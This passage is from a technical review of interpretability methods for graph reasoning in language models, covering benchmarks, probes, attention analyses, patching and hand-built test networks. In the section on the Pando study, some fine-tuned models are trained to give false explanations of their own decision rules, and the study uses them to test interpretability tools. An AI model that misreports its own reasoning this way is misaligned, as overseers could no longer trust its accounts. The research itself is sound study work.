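The answer to both is 6. Other prompts use an adjacency list, which gives each node's neighbours on a separate line, or an adjacency matrix. The graph is the same in every case, but the language model receives different tokens and may compute the answer differently.

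### Benchmarks and scores

Cohen and colleagues name three early benchmarks that pose graph questions as text. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists connectivity, cycles, shortest paths and maximum flow among the tasks in NLGraph (2023). GraphQA, from the 2023 paper *Talk like a Graph*, adds simpler questions, such as how many edges a graph has. CLRS-Text (2024) turns the traces of the CLRS benchmark into text.

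Small models without tools still do badly on some of these tasks. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o-mini averaged 61.3% on GraphQA. It always counted nodes correctly but got only 45.6% of shortest paths and 14.4% of triangle counts right. The best earlier result for triangle counts without code was 40.5%, while GraphTeam, which uses code, reached 99.2%.

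Larger models and models that reason in writing do better. *GTA* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 47.6% on its benchmark with adjacency lists, the model's best format, and that DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.5% with adjacency matrices. Snorkel AI reports 72% for GPT-5 and 84.5% for GPT-5.4 on its SnorkelGraph benchmark. Very long prompts are harder. On *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which tests breadth-first search on graphs that take more than 128,000 tokens to describe, the LLM Stats leaderboard lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. Newer models have since appeared, so the best current scores are probably higher.

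### Five ways to get the right answer

An ordinary program can compute the correct answer to any of these questions, along with a reference trace of the algorithm's steps. Sinha's benchmark GraphStateEval uses such traces and requires a model to write out the queue or stack, the visited nodes and the neighbour lists at every step of BFS, DFS or Dijkstra's algorithm.

The task ground truth is therefore as good as it was for small networks, but there is no model ground truth. A language model could recall the answer, guess it from the number of neighbours, carry out an algorithm in its written reasoning, write a program, or compute the answer in a single forward pass. Researchers can change the prompt to distinguish between these possibilities.

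Renaming a graph's nodes tests whether a model relies on memorized examples or on patterns in the numbering. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) gave ten random numberings to each graph in Erdős, a benchmark with 49 tasks and 100 graphs per task. They tested two Qwen models, two G1 models (versions of those Qwen models fine-tuned on graph problems), and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. One task was to match nodes from two groups. In the original data, the first group always had the lowest numbers and the second group the rest. The G1 models' accuracy fell when renumbering broke this pattern, so they had probably learned to rely on it.

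*Efficient Graph Understanding with LLMs via Structured Context Injection* (2025) names nodes after fictional characters, and one version chooses the names so that the graph resembles the characters' known relationships. Matching the names this way may help a model answer, but it makes the prompt a poor test of an interpretability tool, since the model might recall the relationships instead of reading them from the prompt.

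Reordering the edges tests whether the model relies on their order. Erdős lists edges in the order of a breadth-first search (BFS) from node 1, so the prompt contains part of a reference trace. A probe for BFS levels could therefore succeed by using a node's position in the list. When Herbst and colleagues shuffled sorted edge lists, the G1 models lost the most accuracy. This does not prove that they used a shortcut, because shuffling also adds work. Sorting puts edges with the same first node together, whereas in a shuffled list even a correct algorithm has to search the whole list for each node's neighbours. Renaming nodes doesn't add this work, so a consistent drop after renaming is better evidence of a shortcut.

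The largest model tested, gpt-oss-120B, was the least sensitive to format. It scored 88% with three of the four ways of writing an edge list, and its scores varied by about 3.5 percentage points across all four, compared with 10.5 for the larger G1 model. But gpt-oss reasons in writing before it answers, and it may have first rewritten each graph in a convenient form. Its stable scores therefore don't show that its internal computation is the same for every format.

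Matching degrees removes the neighbour-count heuristic that Ye and colleagues found in their transformers. Consider two graphs with six nodes:

- (1, 2), (2, 3), **(3, 4)**, (4, 5), (5, 6), **(6, 1)**
- (1, 2), (2, 3), **(3, 1)**, (4, 5), (5, 6), **(6, 4)**

The first graph is a ring and the second is two separate triangles. Their lists differ in only two numbers, but only the ring has a path from 1 to 4. Every node has two neighbours in both graphs, so a model that guesses from degrees must give the same answer for both.

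A prompt that forbids written steps and code tests only what the model can do before it produces its first answer token. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses two versions of a reachability prompt that differ only in the answer format. One has just a true-or-false field, and the other adds a field for step-by-step reasoning. With closed models, researchers also have to switch off hidden reasoning and trust that the provider's setting works.

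### How far models search without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) combined the last two precautions in *The Depth Ceiling*. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a source node. The model must name the first node on the branch that ends at the target. All the first nodes have the same number of neighbours, so the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing.

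A small eight-layer transformer, trained separately on each branch length, learned branches of up to three nodes. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. These limits are generous because a model had to clearly beat chance for only one of five branch counts.

The limits apply to learning a search method from final answers at a single depth. Some models that had learned the task on shorter branches also beat chance on branches of eight nodes, although training directly on that length failed. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the search backward from the target, and the models solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and these models also searched much further without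 writing out the search.

Xu and colleagues looked inside only the small transformer. They measured how much of its attention to edges went to the correct branch. On problems it failed to learn, the share was close to that of evenly spread attention, for example 0.34 with three branches and 0.10 with ten. On problems it learned with three or more branches, the share was much higher, and the attention moved backward from the target through the layers. This fits backward chaining, but they did not patch the network to test it.

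### Attention in pretrained models

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of how pretrained models attend to edge lists, *SLASH the Sink*. They found heads in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen3 models whose attention forms a sawtooth pattern along the list, and concluded that the models spontaneously reconstruct the graph.

The measure behind this conclusion has two weaknesses. It counts two tokens as related if they belong to edges with the same first node, and the researchers list such edges next to each other, so a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens could score well. The measure also ignores each edge's second node. In the ring and the two triangles above, every edge has a different first node, so the expected attention pattern is identical for both graphs, although only the ring is connected. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) uses padding and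 random shuffling to keep token positions from affecting attention scores, and a similar control would help with the first weakness.

Liu and colleagues also changed the attention. Language models often put a large share of their attention on the first token, which the literature calls an attention sink. Their method, SLASH, multiplies the sink's weight α₀ by a factor γ below 1 and gives the freed attention to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

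$$\alpha'_0 = \gamma\alpha_0, \qquad \alpha'_j = \alpha_j\left(1 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0}\right) \quad \text{for } j > 0$$

If the sink has 80% of the attention and γ is 0.5, its share falls to 40% and every other weight triples. The researchers chose γ for each model and task on a small separate dataset.

| Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.395 | 0.905 |
| Connectivity | 0.537 | 0.858 |
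| Shortest path | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.174 | 0.367 |

The gains are large, but there are reasons to doubt that they come from a hidden map of the graph. Whether a graph has a cycle is a yes-or-no question, so always giving the more common answer would score at least 0.5. The model's original score of 0.395 suggests that it had a problem with its answers beyond not understanding the graph, and SLASH may have fixed part of that problem. SLASH also strengthens attention to every token except the first, including tokens unrelated to the graph's structure.

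The choice of heads is another difficulty. Changing only the heads that matched the sawtooth pattern lowered cycle accuracy from 0.395 to 0.143, while changing every head in the same layers raised it to 0.905. If the selected heads held the graph and needed amplifying, changing them alone should have helped.

### Patching a short chain of rules

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses activation patching to give a more specific account of a related task. Pretrained Mistral and Gemma models are given two rules and three facts. In one example, C follows from A or B, and E follows from D. The prompt states whether A, B and D are true and asks about C. This resembles a small directed graph, with C as the target and A, B and D as possible starting points.

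To find the relevant components, they changed the question from C to E, so that a correct proof had to begin with D instead of A. They then swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between the two prompts and measured how far this shifted the model's preference from one answer to the other. Four groups of heads mattered. The first finds the rule in question, the second moves that information to the final position, the third finds the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the rule-finding heads put an average of more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule.

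The first step resembles backward chaining, since the model starts from the target and looks for the rule that leads to it. But the chain is only one rule long, so the experiment does not show whether the model would repeat this step on a longer path. On a version of the task that used only "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof only about 83% of the time, and Mistral-7B about 70%.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division into stages for chains of one and two rules. It covers only problems that the models solved (about 75% of the candidates for Qwen3 and 35–40% for Llama-3.1 and Mistral), so it does not explain their failures.

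### Probing for the graph of a proof

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a graph that the prompt does not list, the directed acyclic graph (DAG) formed by the steps of a proof. Their main dataset, ProofWriter, contains short logic problems in plain English. In one problem, Fiona is cold. Cold people are green, green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. Proving that Fiona is nice requires all five rules.

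Each statement about Fiona is a node, and an edge leads from each premise to the conclusion it supports. The researchers defined three quantities for the probes to predict:

- **Depth** is a node's position in the proof, based on the longest path from it to the final answer. "Cold" has depth 0 and "nice" has depth 5.
- **Distance** is the length of the longest directed path between two nodes, if there is one. "Green" and "nice" are at distance 4.
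- **Adjacency** is 1 if an edge joins two nodes and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for "green" and "nice", because the last rule uses both.

For every node, they gave the model the facts and rules followed by that node's statement. They averaged the activations over the statement's tokens to get a vector z, and trained three linear probes:

$$\widehat{\text{depth}}(v) = w_1^\top z_v, \qquad \widehat{\text{dist}}(u,v) = w_2^\top |z_u - z_v|, \qquad \widehat{\text{adj}}(u,v) = \sigma\!\left(w_3^\top |z_u - z_v|\right)$$

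Here σ turns a score into a probability. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25 of 40. Zhong and colleagues then combined the probes' predictions to reconstruct the proof graph. In one example, they recovered five of its six edges at layer 22.

The real probes did much better than three controls. The first control removed the facts and rules and left only the statement, the second replaced the activations with simple word features, and the third shuffled the correct depths, distances and adjacencies. The result therefore depends on how the model processes the statement together with the facts and rules.

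However, these controls do not rule out that the model only detects repeated text. Premises appear word for word in the prompt, while derived conclusions do not, so detecting repetition could be enough to separate many early nodes from later ones. The first control cannot test for this because it removes the prompt. An untrained model would have been a useful fourth control.

The three probes are also less independent than they seem. By the paper's counts, 90% of node pairs whose depths differ by one are adjacent, compared with about 8–11% of pairs with larger differences. Using only the depths, and labeling every pair with a difference of one as adjacent, would give an F1 score of about 0.86. The adjacency probe's success may therefore add little evidence beyond the depth probe's.

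The researchers repeated the measurements while the models wrote out their reasoning. The reconstructed graphs became more accurate during answers that turned out to be correct, but hardly improved during incorrect ones. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed low throughout for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, improved slightly for the 1.7-billion model, and started higher and kept improving for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion models.

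Part of the improvement could come from the text the model writes. A correct answer gradually adds the steps of the proof to the model's context, and later activations can encode them. This can't explain why the larger models started higher, before they had written anything. Their longer activation vectors could, because they give a linear probe more weights to fit.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues tried to repair wrong answers in Qwen3-4B. They stopped the model after 384 tokens and found the places where it had mentioned statements from the correct proof. They shifted the activations there in the direction that brought the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph, then let the model continue. Each shift was at most 0.1% of the activations' size. The table shows how many of the 363 continuations, three for each of 121 problems, were correct.

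| Shifts after | Problems originally wrong | Problems originally right |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

Treating the continuations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.1 for an increase from 47 to 63, and about 0.01 for an increase from 47 to 73. These values are rough, because three continuations of the same problem are not independent. The shifts did not simply make the answers more random, since that would have lowered accuracy on the problems the model originally got right.

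The experiment did not compare its shifts with others of the same size. The method changed only statements from the correct proof, so it may have worked by drawing attention to them, regardless of the direction of the shift. Shifting the same statements in random directions, or towards the graph of a different proof, would test this. Without such a control, the experiment shows that a small change based on knowledge of the correct proof can correct some answers, but not that the model reasons with the graph the probes recover.

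### The bridge experiment

None of these studies checked its tool on a network with a known computation. A bridge experiment would do this by using the same tool, graphs and score on three networks: a transformer with known weights, a small transformer trained on the task, and a pretrained language model.

Star graphs would suit all three. Suppose the clean prompt contains the branches s → a → b → t and s → x → y → z, and asks for the first step from s to t. The answer is a. The corrupted prompt swaps the ends of two edges, so that a leads to y and x leads to b. The answer is then x, but every node has as many neighbours as before. If D is the network's score for a minus its score for x, the effect of patching is

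$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means copying an activation from the clean run changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

The backward-chaining and path-merging transformers suggested earlier, both built by hand, could serve as the networks with known weights. In the backward-chaining transformer, the first lookup copies b in both prompts, so patching the final position after it should have an effect of 0. The second lookup copies a or x, so patching there after it should have an effect of 1. The path-merging transformer could show an effect earlier, because the information it copies with b may already include a or x.

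Researchers would then run the same patches on a trained transformer and on an open pretrained model. The pretrained model should receive random one-token node names and shuffled edges, and answer without writing out steps. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that branches of three nodes are short enough for both models. Reports should include the share of prompts that the pretrained model answers correctly, since patching is hard to interpret when the clean answer is wrong.

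Nobody appears to have published all three stages, although several projects have done parts of the work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests explanations on InterpBench transformers, whose circuits come from known programs. *MIB* (2025) uses standard metrics to score circuit-finding methods across several models, but not on graph problems. Xu and colleagues gave the same star graphs to a small transformer and to pretrained models, but studied attention only in the small one.

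Two studies compared the internal mechanisms of small and pretrained models on the same kind of task, with different results. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to combine two statements while ignoring distracting ones. It guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. They worked out the mechanism behind both phases, and their experiments on language models suggested that it also applies at larger scales.

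Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on their logic task. These reached nearly perfect accuracy, but they mixed processing facts with writing the proof, whereas the pretrained models used separate heads for each step. The tasks differ, so both results could be correct. Neither study included a network with known weights, which would have helped show how much of the difference comes from the methods.

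## What success on a small graph task predicts about frontier models

A tool that correctly describes a small network trained on a graph problem may still be wrong about a frontier model. Its success predicts more when the two networks have more in common and when a bad tool would have been less likely to pass the small test.

### The case for small tests

Small tests take little compute and are easy to repeat. Researchers can retrain the Bellman-Ford network from new starting points, patch each of its 18,240 connections, and publish everything another group needs to check the result. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed frontier model.

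Small tests can also refute a tool. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Claims about a frontier model are hard to falsify because an unexpected circuit could be an error or a discovery. In a network with hand-set weights, a circuit that contradicts the weights is an error. Nerini and colleagues found that some explainers gave high scores to edges whose messages never reached the target. Anyone who wants to use those explainers on a larger network has to explain why the explainers would not make the same mistake there.

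Known weights also let researchers check claims that they cannot check elsewhere. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches kinds of claim to kinds of evidence. Observing activations supports claims about associations, and patching supports claims about the average effect of a change over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an unobserved intervention remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A compiled network provides that supervision because its program gives the correct result of an intervention in advance.

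Some researchers hope that knowledge about toy models will carry over to the largest ones. It may do so if the universality hypothesis is true, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as the idea that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models. The value of a passed test depends partly on this hypothesis, while a failed test is useful either way.

### The case against

The properties that let us know which algorithms these networks run also make the networks unusual. In the Bellman-Ford network, ten weights perform the whole computation and the rest are close to zero, so sorting the weights by size found the circuit as well as more sophisticated tools did. Most of the test networks also do only one task, so a tool doesn't have to separate the circuit for distances from circuits for grammar or arithmetic, as it would in a language model.

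The inputs are simpler too. A graph network reads a few numbers per node, while a language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Words can also be more or less similar in meaning, whereas an edge is either present or absent. Language models also seem to rely on superposition, storing many features in the same neurons, which is unnecessary in a compiled network with four variables and four components.

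Finally, researchers already know the answer on a small graph task. MINAR lets its user choose how many paths to add to a circuit. Someone who expects ten edges knows when to stop, but nobody knows how many to expect in a frontier model.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

These objections weaken a pass more than a failure, as a hypothetical example shows. Call a tool sound if it would describe frontier models correctly, and suppose that half of all tools are sound. On an easy test, 90% of sound tools and 60% of unsound ones pass. The probability that a tool is sound after a pass is then

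$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

After a failure, the probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. A pass raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and a failure lowers it by 30.

Now suppose that a harder test stops nearly all unsound tools, at the price of failing more sound ones.

| Hypothetical test | Sound tools that pass | Unsound tools that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
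|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Harder | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

Passing the harder test is much stronger evidence that a tool is sound than passing the easy one, though failing it is slightly weaker evidence against the tool, because a sound tool has more ways to fail. The easy test is therefore good for initial screening, while the harder one is better for deciding which tools to trust.

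Repeating the easy test probably won't make up the difference, because the passes are unlikely to be independent. A tool that succeeds because the weights are sparse will succeed on every sparse network, so a fifth pass adds almost no evidence to the first. If the passes were independent, each would multiply the odds that the tool is sound by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and five would raise them from 1:1 to about 7.6:1, slightly higher than after one pass of the harder test.

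Nobody has measured these pass rates. Plain weight size succeeded on the Bellman-Ford test, which suggests that unsound tools had a high pass rate on it.

### Many explanations for one small network

The example assumes that each network has one correct description. Méloux and colleagues found that the usual criteria seldom identify just one. In their small XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the answers perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network.

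As each of the two hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

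XOR has only four basic inputs, so many explanations can fit its answers. A shortest-path task has far more possible inputs and should rule out more explanations. The Bellman-Ford theorem leaves only one circuit, apart from the choice of neurons, but it relies on a sparsity penalty that ordinary training lacks. A tool that finds this circuit has therefore not been tested on the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues describe.

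Networks with the same accuracy can also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to compute parity. All reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer in each network. To test each set, they copied its activations from a run on another input and checked whether the output followed that input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

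They repeated this on a language task with GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random initialization. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while each of the five needed two. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the five also needed three, and one model went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A graph test should therefore use several training runs and establish the ground truth separately for each.

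### Explanations that fail on new inputs

An explanation can also match a network on familiar inputs and fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to close nested brackets, then used a method similar to PCA to reduce the dimensions of the vectors that determine attention. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

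A different simplification forced each position to attend to a single earlier position. This made the model slightly better than the original at deeper nesting, so a researcher who relied on it would instead have overestimated the original.

The same problem appeared in models that complete code. One model trained on Java had a head that behaved like an induction head. Simplifying that head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for unfamiliar programming languages.

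One likely reason is that the strongest patterns in a network's vectors are not always the ones it needs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four. The dispute over grid-shaped representations also began with plots of two principal components.

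Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internals on familiar inputs reveal what it will do on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Only the counting rule accepts sequences such as "())(", and the training data contained none of these.

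All the transformers were at least 99% accurate on familiar data, but on the new sequences most followed one or the other of the two rules, and a few judged a sequence by its first bracket alone. Li and colleagues found attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Attention patterns on familiar data did predict behaviour on new data, since transformers with such a head usually followed the nesting rule.

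They then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Some transformers had heads that consistently attended to violations of the nesting rule, and these transformers followed the rule less well after the change. Others had a second type of head, which attended to violations or non-violations depending on how the sequence ended. These transformers followed the rule better after the change, even though the second type of head predicted the rule.

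The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new sequences were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar sequences could have dismissed heads that mattered a great deal on new ones. Patching a graph network only on graphs like those in its training data would be the equivalent mistake.

This success at prediction may be hard to repeat on a frontier model. Li and colleagues had hundreds of transformers to compare and knew both candidate rules. They expect individual heads to play a less isolated role in larger models.

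### What has carried over to language models

The best evidence of transfer comes from methods whose justification doesn't depend on the size of the network. He, Wu and colleagues developed a statistical test for claims about a network's internal mechanism and checked it first on small systems with exactly known answers. They proved that a test which is certain to confirm a true claim needs, on average, at least

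$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Here α is the permitted probability of confirming a false claim, and D* is the information that each intervention provides, on average, to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300 interventions.

They then applied the test to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, registering each claim and its expected cost in advance. The test confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of the certified claims fell within the predicted cost range. This is a clear case of a method working on small systems and then on larger ones. But the claims were narrow, for example that a set of at most three heads carries the answer, and did not identify the algorithm.

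Findings can also carry over between language models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts to translate directions from one model, such as the direction that controls refusals, into another. They tested 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that how much carried over depended on the data used to fit the map. The method needs inputs that both models can process, so it can't directly transfer findings from a graph network that reads numbers to a language model that reads text.

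Circuit searches in language models face a trade-off that the Bellman-Ford test cannot reveal, because the same ten weights in the Bellman-Ford network handle every graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are similar across examples of a task but also overlap heavily between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task but change from example to example.

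*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the circuits EAP-IG finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. EAP-IG recovered the Bellman-Ford circuit exactly, but that test could not reveal this sensitivity because a list of edge weights cannot be paraphrased.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the ten, so part of how it worked was known. Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant information.

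A language model then received ten of the copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the copy's other decisions. When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

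Gradient-based methods also did well on the Bellman-Ford network, which is weak evidence that success on a graph test predicts usefulness elsewhere. The evidence is weak because the two tests measure different things. *Pando* establishes which pieces of information determine the decision, but not how the weights process them, and it does not claim that the models store an explicit decision tree. A tool's score on *Pando* also depends on how well another model, GPT-5.1, uses the tool's output, and a newer model might get more out of the same tools.

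### Learning to find circuits in unfamiliar networks

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* measures transfer between small networks. Its method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), treats a transformer's components and connections as a graph and trains a GNN to identify which connections belong to the circuit. The training set contained 25 pairs of a transformer and a task, all with known circuits, and the test set contained 16 others. The researchers kept pairs with similar programs or identical circuits in the same set, so the GNN couldn't succeed by memorizing a circuit. The largest network in the test set had 1,520 connections, compared with 262 in the training set.

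GCL reached a median AUC of 0.946 on the test set, just behind EAP-IG, which analyses each network from scratch. Without message passing, the median fell to 0.926. Some of what GCL learned about circuits therefore carried over to new networks, and using the arrangement of the connections helped a little.

The circuits GCL returned were much less accurate than you would expect from the AUC. When GCL could return no more connections than the true circuit contains, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. Both results can be true because the circuits are small. In a network with 262 connections, a typical circuit contains 5.7% of them, or about 15. With an AUC of 0.946, an average circuit connection ranks below roughly 5.4% of the other 247, or about 13 wrong connections, which is enough to fill much of a list of 15.

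The study also shows that a method's behavioural score can disagree with how well it identifies a network's true connections. Frontier models have no known circuits, so researchers can only measure how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour. *MIB* does this for four language models by averaging the share of behaviour that circuits of increasing size recover. On the 16 test networks, a method called Subnetwork Probing scored 0.952 on this measure and GCL scored 0.820, although the two were about equally good at identifying the true connections. EAP-IG did well on both measures. A high behavioural score on a frontier model is therefore some evidence that a circuit is correct, but it can't replace a comparison with the true circuit.

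All 41 networks came from short programs that process sequences, and none was an ordinary language model. The results support transfer from one artificial network to another, which is a much smaller step than transfer to a frontier model.

### Making the test harder

Researchers can remove many of the easy routes to success and still know the correct answer.

| Change | Easy route that it closes | Closest attempt so far |
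|---|---|---|
| Dense weights | Picking the largest weights | InterpBench, for sequence programs |
| Rotated vectors | Reading each variable from its own component | Apparently none on graph algorithms |
| Several tasks in one network | Treating every active part as the circuit | Small networks with up to six logic gates |
| A planted shortcut | Reporting the textbook algorithm | False explanations in *Pando* |
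| A blind choice among algorithms | Adjusting the tool until it gives the expected answer | Hidden decision rules in *Pando* |

Dense weights are difficult to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes an attempt to turn 30 more programs into InterpBench-style transformers. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight usable networks.

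Rotating a network's node vectors requires no training. If h is the vector of a node and Q is a rotation matrix, the researcher replaces h with Qh, multiplies every matrix that writes to the vector by Q, and multiplies every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of Q. The network's outputs stay the same. In the compiled Bellman-Ford network, node b ends with a distance of 3 and an id of 0.5. Rotating these two components by 45 degrees turns them into 1.77 and 2.47, neither of which is the distance. A linear probe can still recover the distance as (1.77 + 2.47)/√2 = 3, but a search for a single "distance component" will fail. Rotation works where a network adds or averages vectors, as attention does, but it would break a network that takes the minimum of each component separately.

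To create superposition, the researcher has to store more variables than the vector has dimensions, for example three variables in two dimensions along directions 120 degrees apart. Rotation does not do this, since the vector still has one dimension for each variable. With three variables in two dimensions, reading one variable gives its value minus half the sum of the other two. The distances would no longer be exact, so the researcher would have to check again whether the network still runs the algorithm.

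Putting more tasks in one network could make a circuit harder to find but its correct description less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of valid explanations fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. MINAR's seven-task network is a realistic test case, but nobody knows its true circuits. Compiling two graph algorithms into one network would provide a test case with known circuits.

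A researcher could plant a shortcut of known strength in the connectivity networks of Ye and colleagues by setting a and b by hand in aA² + b dd^T, where a is the strength of the algorithmic channel and b that of the heuristic channel. For two nodes in the same ten-node clique, the terms are 10a and 100b, so with b = a/100 the shortcut contributes one eleventh of the score. A good tool should report both terms and roughly how much each contributes. Researchers could also run a graph version of the experiment by Li and colleagues by training many such networks on graphs where both terms give the right answer and using separate cliques as the unfamiliar data.

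In a blind test, one researcher could build ten networks, choosing at random between Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm for each, and give them to a colleague without labels. Both algorithms return the same distances, so the colleague would have to rely on the tool. A colleague who guessed would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. The two algorithms' networks should not differ in irrelevant ways, such as the number of non-zero weights, or a poor tool could still tell them apart. The private test set of *MIB* and the claims that He, Wu and colleagues registered in advance are related precautions, but neither involves choosing between two algorithms. The bridge experiment could use the same procedure, with the colleague committing to a description of the pretrained model before learning which hand-built networks the tool had identified correctly.
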